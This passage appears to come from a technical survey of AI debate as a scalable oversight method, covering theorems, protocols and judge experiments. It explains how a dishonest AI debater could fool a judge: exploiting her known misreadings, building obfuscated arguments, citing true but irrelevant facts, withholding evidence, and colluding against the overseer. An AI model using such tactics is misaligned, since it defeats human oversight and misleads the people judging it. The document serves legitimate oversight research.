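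After ten rounds they are arguing about one charge, which the claimant says is $150. The manager looks it up, finds it is $50 and rules against the claimant. She has done ten additions and one look-up instead of adding 1,024 numbers. A list of about a million charges would take twenty rounds. If the original total had been true, the claimant could have given true figures in every round, and the challenger could not have won by choosing different halves. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a limit so large that the judge could never check every candidate.

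The manager finds the false charge mainly because the challenger knows where it is and directs her to it. Without a challenger, if the claimant gave her a list with one false charge and she checked one entry at random, she would find the error with probability 1/1,024.

The theorem relies on a judge program suited to each problem, and a human judge may not resemble any of those programs. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. A winning strategy can exist even if no training method can find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it tempting to conclude that people could supervise AIs solving PSPACE problems, but argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

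The halving method also fails for simulations that involve chance. Suppose a debater predicts how Repair A will perform over 30 days, each with a 10% chance of an overload. The debater could describe an overload every day. No single day would look impossible to the judge, but the chance of that sequence is one in $10^{30}$ if the days are independent. Fixing the random numbers in advance would restore the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that realistic AIs could learn to play the resulting game.

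### An early test with handwritten digits

In the 2018 paper's main experiment, which used no language, Irving and colleagues trained a neural network on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network learned to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels, and it served as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A search program chose each move after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game.

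| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest debater's win rate, liar free to change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest debater's win rate, liar committed to one claim | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit in advance clearly mattered, because it could no longer change its answer to suit the pixels already revealed. The committed version was still not easy for the honest debater, because the program played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as lost if the liar won any of them.

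The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To show that a 5 was not an 8, the honest debater needed to point to the blank space where the extra stroke of an 8 would be, and the rules didn't allow it. Similarly, a manager who accepts only log entries as evidence gives an AI no way to prove that something never happened.

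The experiment imitated an information gap, since the judge lacked pixels that the debaters had. It was also a favourable case for debate, because both debaters saw the same image, neither could fake a pixel, and the search program had full access to the judge when choosing its moves.

### Mistakes by the judge and the debaters

The outcome of the dispute over the charges depends entirely on the manager's last look-up. Suppose she misreads ten particular entries out of 1,024, always in the same way. Her error rate is below 1%, so a liar who had to place a false figure at random would rarely benefit. But a liar who has learned which ten entries she misreads can put the false figure in one of them, in a way that fits her mistake, and win every time. Judge hacking in debate would work this way, so a judge's average accuracy can greatly overstate her reliability once debaters have learned her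 weaknesses.

Irving and colleagues worry in particular about *belief bias*, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions they judge badly. They also expect that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' ability becomes the main limit, but they say nobody knows whether people are above that threshold. The review of the field in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes the same idea, that debate usefully improves judgment only once the judge reaches a minimum level of capability.

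Letting the judge check a few facts does not necessarily help. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small test with language models in which the larger of two judges sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of debates when it had no access to the facts, and in 9.4% when it could ask a fact-checking model two questions. Sometimes the fact-checker wrongly rejected a true statement. At other times the judge confirmed a statement that was true but irrelevant, and gave the debater who made it too much credit. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, although that test covered only 39 debates.

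Optimal play is another demanding assumption. The original theorem lets the debaters use unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong. Real debaters may face an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw they cannot feasibly locate. Later debate protocols require less of the debaters but cover fewer problems. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes honesty the best strategy whatever the opponent does, but only for problems that are stable enough.

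The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose having the same AI play both sides. They also suggest letting each side read the other's internal activity, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge. Training could still alternate between honesty and lying. Both sides might learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, which would make lying a winning strategy again.

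### Debaters who know different things

If the challenger has never seen the 1,024 charges and the claimant has altered only one, the challenger has to guess in every round which half contains the false figure. It guesses right ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so the debate is no better than the manager's random check. A challenger with partial knowledge does better, but its errors compound over the ten rounds. If it picks the right half 90% of the time, it reaches the false charge in only 35% of debates. If it picks the right half 99% of the time, it reaches the false charge in 90% of debates.

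In the dispute over the two repairs, a single missing fact can be enough to mislead the manager. Suppose Repair A also cancels legitimate refunds, and only the AI arguing for Repair A has read the log entry that shows this. That AI has no reason to mention the problem and its opponent doesn't know about it, so the manager never hears of it, even though the two AIs' interests are completely opposed. If the AI arguing for Repair B had read the entry, it would have quoted it.

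The manager can infer something from the opponent's silence if she knows how well informed it is. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Repair A has such a defect, and that the AI arguing for Repair B would find it 80% of the time if it existed. When that AI reports nothing, her estimate falls from 50% to about 17%. If the AI had no access to the relevant logs, its silence would leave her estimate at 50%.

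She could also demand that the AI arguing for Repair A prove that refunds still work, and treat failure as a bad sign. This uses Milgrom and Roberts' result for a well-informed decision-maker, so it works only if she knows to ask about refunds and if a sound repair could pass the test. A simpler precaution is to give both AIs the same files.

A debater with plenty of evidence can still be at a disadvantage if it doesn't know what evidence its opponent has. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether past minimum wage increases were accompanied by higher or lower productivity. Of 40 historical cases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists with opposed views know all the cases, and the politician has time to check only four from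 each. Both can supply four genuine examples, so the examples don't at first seem to help the politician tell which side has more.

The solution is to announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as one for countries with seven letters in their names. The letters have nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases has a better chance of finding four that fit. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32, but only 70 ways to choose them from 8. Heckett and Conitzer prove that if each economist knows which cases the other can use, some rule of this general kind picks the better-supported side with an error of at most 0.0035%. The economist with more cases has so many possible sets of four that one of them almost certainly beats every set the opponent can offer.

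An economist who does not know the opponent's cases cannot tailor a reply to them. The politician can instead rank all possible sets of four at random, announce the ranking, and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The wrong side then wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.19%, which is more than fifty times the other figure. Heckett and Conitzer show that the difference is sometimes unavoidable. When the deserving side has $m$ options and the other has $n$, no rule can get the error below $n/2m$ in some situations where evidence is hidden. If both sides know each other's options, the error can fall much faster as $m/n$ grows.

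Giving a debater more evidence can make the judge's verdict less reliable. In one of their examples, each debater holds one of rock, paper and scissors, and the debater who ought to win always holds the one that beats the opponent's, so the judge can reach the right verdict by applying the usual rules. If that debater instead holds all three but doesn't know what the opponent holds, it has to guess which one to play, and no judging rule can keep the chance of a wrong verdict below one in six.

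Heckett and Conitzer's best results also depend on the side that should win having many more arguments, all of which the judge can verify. An AI that can produce thousands of true but misleading examples for the wrong side would benefit from the same rules.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, asks when a second model with different knowledge improves the final answer. The analysis represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a mathematical space, and scores an answer by how far it points in a preferred direction. If the better model can score $K$ alone, and the other model's additional knowledge is worth $\eta$, then pooling their knowledge raises the score by

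$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2} - K$$

With $K = 0.8$, additional knowledge worth $\eta = 0.1$ raises the score by only 0.006, while additional knowledge worth $\eta = 0.6$ raises it by 0.2. If the two models know exactly the same things, $\eta$ is zero and debate gains nothing over one model criticising its own answers. Young concludes that using the same AI on both sides, as Irving and colleagues recommend, removes debate's advantage.

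That conclusion depends on Young's assumption that the judge scores every answer perfectly. In the dispute over the 1,024 charges, both debaters could know every figure, and the manager would still need the challenger because she cannot add them all up herself. Young's result is about finding a better answer, whereas Irving and colleagues mainly want to help a weak judge reject a bad one. Different knowledge may still help the judge reject bad answers, since identical models can share blind spots. Young cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that more capable models increasingly make the same mistakes and that diversity among models improves oversight.

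Young also shows how the desire to win can stop two AIs from combining what they know. Suppose one AI understands the payment code and the other understands refunds. A repair that uses both kinds of knowledge is worth 10 to each of them. If both keep to their own safe proposals, the result is worth 7 to each, and if only one contributes, it is worth 2. Each AI also gets a bonus for arguing for its own proposal. With a bonus of 2, contributing is worth 10 and holding back is worth 7 + 2 = 9, so the AI that moves first contributes and the other follows. With a bonus of 4, holding back is worth 11, so the first AI keeps its knowledge to itself, the second does the same, and the manager gets the repair worth 7.

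## What if a false argument is too long or too hard to refute?

In the dispute over the 1,024 charges, the challenger won because it knew which half of the list contained the false figure. Giving both AIs the same files does not guarantee that the challenger will know where an error is. Both AIs may be sure that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say which step of the argument for it is wrong. This is called the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

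In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe running into such arguments while testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. At first, dishonest debaters could avoid losing by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules. To prevent evasion, each debater had to state a set of claims, and the debate then continued on one disputed claim at a time. To stop debaters from deciding later what an ambiguous statement had meant, the researchers added *cross-examination*, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot adjust its answer accordingly.

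One tactic still worked after these changes. For every physics question they studied, Barnes and Christiano could build a false argument that they could not tell apart from an honest one. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and must support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues for the claim, then repeats the procedure. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument therefore almost certainly relies on at least one false claim, and the debater does not need to know which.

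Barnes and Christiano give sample arguments but no win rates, so their evidence does not show how often the tactic fools a judge. They are also less sure how much the tactic adds in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other ways to cause confusion.

### An argument with a thousand steps

Suppose the AI that favours Repair A gives a 1,000-step argument that the repair will handle every kind of payment, and the conclusion holds only if every step is true. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

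$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The opposing AI can correctly object that the argument probably contains a mistake. But when the manager asks where, it cannot tell her.

She could check some steps herself. If exactly one step is false, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it by checking one step at random. She would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. If she does not know whether any step is false, and she checks 100 and finds them all true, her confidence in the whole argument rises only from 37% to 41%, because the other 900 steps must also be true.

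If the argument is sound, a dishonest opponent can make exactly the same objection. In both cases the manager sees a long argument, one AI that calls it reliable and another that says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. The steps she checks are always true if the argument is sound and almost always true if it is flawed. To be 90% confident in the conclusion, she would need each step to have a 99.99% chance of being true, and a few spot checks cannot distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%. Barnes and Christiano had the same problem with their honest arguments. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

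Making the debaters equally capable does not solve this, because finding a flaw can be much harder than knowing that one exists. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater could claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some value and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But an opponent who could always tell which claim is false could use that ability to find the factors, and nobody knows a fast general method for factoring large numbers.

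Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the quick test. They found nothing comparable that an honest debater could point to in the physics arguments. A judge also cannot reject every argument that differs from the way the debater really reached its belief, because an expert may rely on intuition built up over many cases and need a long, unfamiliar argument to justify the same conclusion to a layperson.

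Researchers studying debate concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw if the argument were false. Either the argument must be short enough for the debaters to search, or it must take many errors to overturn the conclusion. Later researchers have developed debate rules for both cases.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with arguments that the debaters can search completely. The debate is *doubly efficient* because the honest AI and the judge both need little computation. Two AIs, called provers, can do only a polynomial amount of computation. The verifier, a program that uses much less computation than the provers, decides who wins and can put questions to a person. The provers can predict the person's answers, but nobody can inspect how the person reaches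 them.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the simplest version in three steps:

1. The first prover writes out its whole solution. Wherever a step needs human judgement, it predicts what a person would say.
2. The second prover reads the solution and points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The verifier examines only that step, asking a person at most one question. The second prover wins if the step is wrong, and the first wins if it is right.

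Whether the solution has 1,000 steps or a million, the second prover checks all of them and the person judges only one. An obfuscated argument cannot succeed here, because the second prover can evaluate every step and so finds the false one by reading. This makes lying harder than refuting a lie in this setting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest prover needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, and that it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

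The theorem covers problems that a person could settle by following written instructions for long enough. It also covers problems where the AI proposes a solution and a justification that people could check with enough time. Together, these form a smaller class than the PSPACE problems covered by the original theorem.

Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which human judgements are random. In their example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out studies with clear flaws. It leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the second prover disputes this, the verifier asks a number of people and compares the share who see a clear flaw with 75%.

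Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. This version therefore requires that changing every probability by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the chance of a "yes" at the end by less than $K\varepsilon$, for some number $K$. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it can still be very large. With $K = 1$ and the constants in the published protocol, the method needs roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, and guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning. Researchers rarely try to keep such constants small in a proof, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different ones, but the theorem does not show that the method is practical.

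A more basic limitation is that the AI must write its reasoning in steps that a person could check. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each based on a rule of thumb it learned in training, and each step takes 1,000 simpler ones to justify to a person. The full written argument then has a million steps. The AI could instead write out only its own 1,000 steps and expand the one its opponent disputes, for a total of 2,000. But an obfuscated argument can still succeed if the opponent cannot tell which of the 1,000 steps is wrong.

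*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the second debater could respond by giving the first similar problems to which it has secretly planted the answers, to test whether anyone can solve problems of that kind. This works only in some cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if people answer some of the verifier's questions wrongly.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

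*Prover–estimator debate*, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced in 2025, does not require the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. The debate works as follows:

1. The *prover* states whether a claim is true, and the *estimator* gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for these, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
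3. The prover chooses one subclaim to pursue, and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover's payoff is

$$w\,a\,(z - p)$$

Here $p$ is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion. The prover sets $a$ to $+1$ to indicate that $p$ is too low, $-1$ if too high and $0$ if about right. In the last round, $z$ is the person's verdict, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, a random draw from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims determines $z$, so the prover can gain when the estimates contradict each other. The weight $w$ grows from round to round, which lets an honest prover recover any earlier losses. The prover can also earn a small reward at the start if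 the estimator agrees with its answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the 1,000-step argument contains one false step that neither AI can find. The prover splits the argument into ten blocks of 100 steps. The estimator can tell that exactly one block is bad, so it gives the whole argument a 0% chance of being correct and each block a 90% chance. The prover chooses a block and splits it into ten groups of ten steps, and the estimator gives each group 99%. The prover then chooses a group, and the estimator gives each of its ten steps 99.9%.

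Finally, the prover picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. If it is guessing, the step is true 999 times in 1,000, when the prover gains 0.001, and false once, when it loses 0.999, so its average gain is zero. Its average gain from the earlier rounds is also zero because the estimates are consistent with one another. Under the original rules, the estimator would usually have lost this debate because it could not find the false step. Here, it can keep the prover from gaining on average by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

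### Stable and unstable arguments

The estimator can use the same tactic against a sound argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and the prover knows it. The estimator can still claim that exactly one is false and give each step a 99.9% probability of being true. Each estimate is too low, but the prover gains only 0.001 by saying so. The estimator can therefore reject a true conclusion with almost no penalty.

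The main theorem therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, even if the errors are arranged in the most damaging way.

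For example, suppose the prover claims that Repair A passes more than half of 90 test runs, because it passed 60 of them. The claim is false only if at least 15 of those passes are mistakes. If the mistakes are equally likely to be any 15 of the 60, each pass has a 25% chance of being one. The estimator must therefore doubt every pass by 25% to reject the conclusion completely, so $\rho = 1/0.25 = 4$. If it doubts each pass by only 5%, it can doubt the conclusion by at most 20%.

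If the repair passed only 46 runs, a single mistake would overturn the claim. The estimator could then reject the claim completely by giving each pass about a 2.2% chance of being wrong, so $\rho = 46$. The argument in which all 1,000 steps must be true has $\rho = 1{,}000$.

The theorem assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument, that the argument is stable and that people judge the final subclaims correctly. An honest prover then earns at least a known amount against any estimator. A suitable estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average payoff below that amount even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated. Instability therefore causes the method to reject some true conclusions but does not help false ones. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator adapts to whatever strategy the prover has chosen, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

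Several things could stop this from working in practice:

- The estimator's computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, $q$. The bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.
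- The reward for honesty shrinks with each level of splitting. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the guaranteed payoff is 1/256, where the last round alone can be worth up to 1.
- The guarantee against dishonest provers is an average over many questions, so the method may fail on a particular one.

Nobody knows how many important arguments are stable. A conclusion drawn from many independent experiments may be stable, but a mathematical proof usually is not. The paper suggests using Lean for mathematical subclaims. An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. Three researchers who have since become co-authors corrected the theorem in the July 2026 revision.

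### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater can win immediately by showing that the argument is less stable than the rules allow. Otherwise, it chooses a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

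In the example with 60 passes, if the repair did not really pass more than half of the 90 runs, at least 15 of the 60 claimed passes must be false. A claimed pass picked at random is therefore false at least 25% of the time. In general, the second debater picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$ at each level, and exposes a false conclusion after $d$ levels with probability at least

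$$\rho^{-d}$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, a single debate might have only a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, so 147 debates are enough to catch it with 90% probability. If every conclusion instead required ten subclaims to be true, $\rho$ would be 10, and 147 debates might catch a false claim only 14% of the time.

This guarantee applies to each question separately, unlike the one for prover–estimator debate. Training should also be easier, because a debater's best strategy does not depend on its opponent's. The first debater must still be able to find a stable argument and answer its subclaims, and the person must judge correctly.

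The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better on a given argument if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Finding the flaw takes a number of questions proportional to $\rho^d$ if the bottom-level questions are all different. This count includes the honest debater's predictions of what a person would say. The result is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the person answers one question but the second prover must read everything.

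These results make Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion precise. The second debater finds flaws by random checking, and no cleverer search does much better within this model. To do better, a protocol would need to use something about how people judge beyond the answers they give. The paper offers no method for this and expresses doubt that the techniques that work for mathematical problems would carry over to human judgement.

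### How much the judge has to read

Judging a debate also takes human time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. The bits can come from the debate or from the original data.

Suppose the answer depends on a computation made of simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the result of every operation. The other gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads the position, the disputed result and the two bits that went into it. For a computation with $s$ operations, this takes at most about

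$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. That is 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. If the answer depends on every bit of the data, the judge cannot do much better. Someone who reads 20 bits, choosing each one in light of the last, can consult only about a million different places. Choosing places at random saves at most about three bits, even if the judge may err up to a third of the time.

The main theorem extends this to every problem in PSPACE. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error, so their theorem does not address obfuscated arguments. They leave open whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way. The number of bits is also a poor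 measure of human effort if the disputed step is whether a medical study has a serious flaw.

### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

In these protocols, the debaters can already predict how the judge will rule, but in training they have to learn to do this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) studies this problem. For each question in a series, a *proposer* gives an answer, a *responder* argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and nobody tells them the right answers.

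One example shows how training debaters to win can fail. The same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. The judge gives the right answer if the proposer uses the good argument, but repeats the responder's answer if it uses the bad one. Suppose the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and the responder agrees. The judge then confirms the wrong answer, so the proposer has no reason to change it, and both debaters stay wrong forever. If the proposer's starting answer and argument are random, this happens a quarter of the time.

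If the goal is to minimise worst-case losses, every responder does equally badly, even one that agrees with the proposer, because a proposer with the good argument always wins. But a responder trained to win seems unlikely to agree with its opponent. The paper instead counts only the losses that the responder could have avoided. By this measure, a responder that always contradicts the proposer does best, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

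Even with this better goal, opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. In another example, the answers to all but one question are known in advance, and the hard part is guessing which argument will convince the judge. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters may get half the answers wrong. However, the cooperating debaters in this model both want to find the truth. Developers cannot assume that of an AI they are still training, and two AIs that cooperated towards another goal would be colluding against the overseer.

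Learning through debate is also very sensitive to wrong verdicts. The *debate learning dimension*, $d$, is the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters make in the worst case, if the judge is reliable and they do not randomise. The paper constructs cases in which $k$ wrong verdicts cause mistakes in proportion to $k \times d$. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the right answers except for $k$ errors, the number of mistakes is about $k$ plus smaller terms. A randomised method can keep the expected number of mistakes in debate below $16kd$. These are worst cases, so they do not show how sensitive training with real judges would be.

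### When the person checking makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human error directly. In its method, one AI defends a claim and a person checks parts of it, so it is not a debate. If a check fails, she rejects the claim. Each check that passes gives her some evidence, and she accepts the claim once she has enough.

Suppose a repair must meet ten requirements, and the manager checks one at random each time. If the repair fails at least one of them, a correct check misses the problem with probability at most $q = 0.9$. If she carries out each check correctly with probability at least $c$, a false claim passes with probability at most

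$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

Each pass multiplies her evidence by $1/\bar{q}$. If she accepts only when her evidence reaches 20, she accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/20, whatever the AI says.

With $c = 0.99$, she needs 29 passes. But every check could also make her reject a good repair by mistake. If the AI always answers her questions adequately, she is guaranteed only about a 75% chance ($0.99^{29}$) of accepting a good repair. With $c = 0.95$, she needs 31 passes and the guarantee falls to 20%. With 1,000 requirements and $c = 0.99$, she would need 3,025 passes, and the guarantee would be practically zero. She would do better to check ten requirements one by one, so random checks make sense only if a complete check would take too long and a false claim would fail many of the checks.

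Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee only for tasks where someone can supply valid values for $q$ and $c$. They have not measured these values for people, since their experiments used a second language model in place of the human. Answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

The value of $c$ must also hold for every check and every answer the AI might give. A manager who randomly slips in 1% of checks meets this condition with $c = 0.99$, but one who always misreads the same requirement does not, even if she gets everything else right, because her chance of checking that requirement correctly is zero.

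## Does debate help a judge who lacks evidence, or one who lacks ability?

To test debate, experimenters need to know the right answer and find a judge who is less informed or less capable than the debaters. Some hide a document from the judge, which creates an information gap. Others show everyone the same material and choose a judge who is worse at the task, which creates an ability gap. Debate has usually helped judges who lack a document, but results are mixed for judges who lack ability. In the experiments below, the AI debaters are prompted to argue but have not been trained to win.

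### Debates about a hidden story

The earliest tests of debate on text were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write convincing cases for a right answer and a wrong one. These arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text to answer the questions. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

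*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with longer exchanges and skilled debaters. Most of the 19 participants belonged to a university debate team. The debaters had read a story from the QuALITY collection and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge saw only the arguments and quotes, could question both sides, and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time.

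When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the consultant and argued for the wrong answer, judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a human consultant did the same. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had not used the available evidence well. More skilled arguers should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

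Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges became more accurate as language-model debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. To make a model more persuasive without training it, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most convincing one.

| Who argued and who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
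|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (2023) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (2023) | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, people judged (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, a model judged (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between guessing without the story and reading it, and consultancy closed about 13%.

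### What a hidden story leaves out

The judge in these experiments could have answered most of the questions if she could have read the story. The debaters helped her mainly by finding the relevant passages. In the human debates of 2023, they revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Her position is like that of the manager who has not seen the server logs but would understand them. The results are weaker evidence about whether debate helps the manager who has the whole program in front of her but cannot read it.

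A verified quote is also unusually good evidence, because the software can confirm that a sentence appears in a story but cannot confirm in the same way that a step of reasoning is sound. When the judge lacks only a document, reading it helps more than debate does. Kenton and colleagues found that every model they tried as a judge did best when it simply read the article.

Experimenters can also narrow an information gap by letting the judge look up a few facts, but this does not always help. The debates in the April 2026 test described earlier were about three invented worlds, and only the debaters and a fact-checking model had read descriptions of these worlds. Both the larger and the smaller judge became less accurate when they asked the fact-checking model two questions. The smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6% to 26.1%. Each error rate comes from 318 debates, three on each of 106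 questions.

Some of the damage came from badly worded questions. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that it had paid but not whether there was a dispute. The fact-checker should have replied that the text did not address the question, but it answered "no", which made an honest debater look unreliable. Errors of this kind explained about 60% of the cases in which checking made the larger judge switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

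The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant, then sided with the dishonest debater who had said it. Suppose all the statements in an honest case are true, and 80% of those in a dishonest case are. If the judge starts out undecided and one randomly chosen statement from a debater passes a check, the judge's confidence that the debater is honest should rise from 50% to only 56%. A judge who treats the check as settling the question will often be wrong. A dishonest debater could make this worse by adding more true but irrelevant statements.

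### When the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the article that the questions were about. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same text as the debaters. The ninth used images that everyone could see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

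Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges answering alone are a harder baseline to beat. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than alone.

On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse with debate than alone.
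- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues regard the middle two judges as the most informative, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate therefore had little or no benefit for the kind of ability gap they wanted to study.

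They suggest that the judges may have lacked practice. Developers train language models mostly to answer questions directly, so weighing two opposed arguments is unfamiliar. In a later experiment that supports this, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini to judge debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4o. With a debate to read, these judges scored about 6 percentage points higher on exam questions than versions fine-tuned on the same questions without debates. GPT-3.5 without this practice showed no such benefit.

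### Why accuracy can mislead

A real AI adviser would usually choose which answer to defend. When Kenton and colleagues analysed cases in which the AI defended the answer it would have chosen, the main benefit of debate was that judges rejected more wrong answers. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were slightly less likely to accept right answers than in open consultancy, and much less likely to accept wrong ones.

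A judge's overall accuracy can hide whether debate helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones is correct 82% of the time. If debate leads her to accept 85% of the right answers and only half of the wrong ones, she is still correct about 82% of the time. But training on her verdicts would reward 90% of the AI's mistakes in the first case and 50% in the second.

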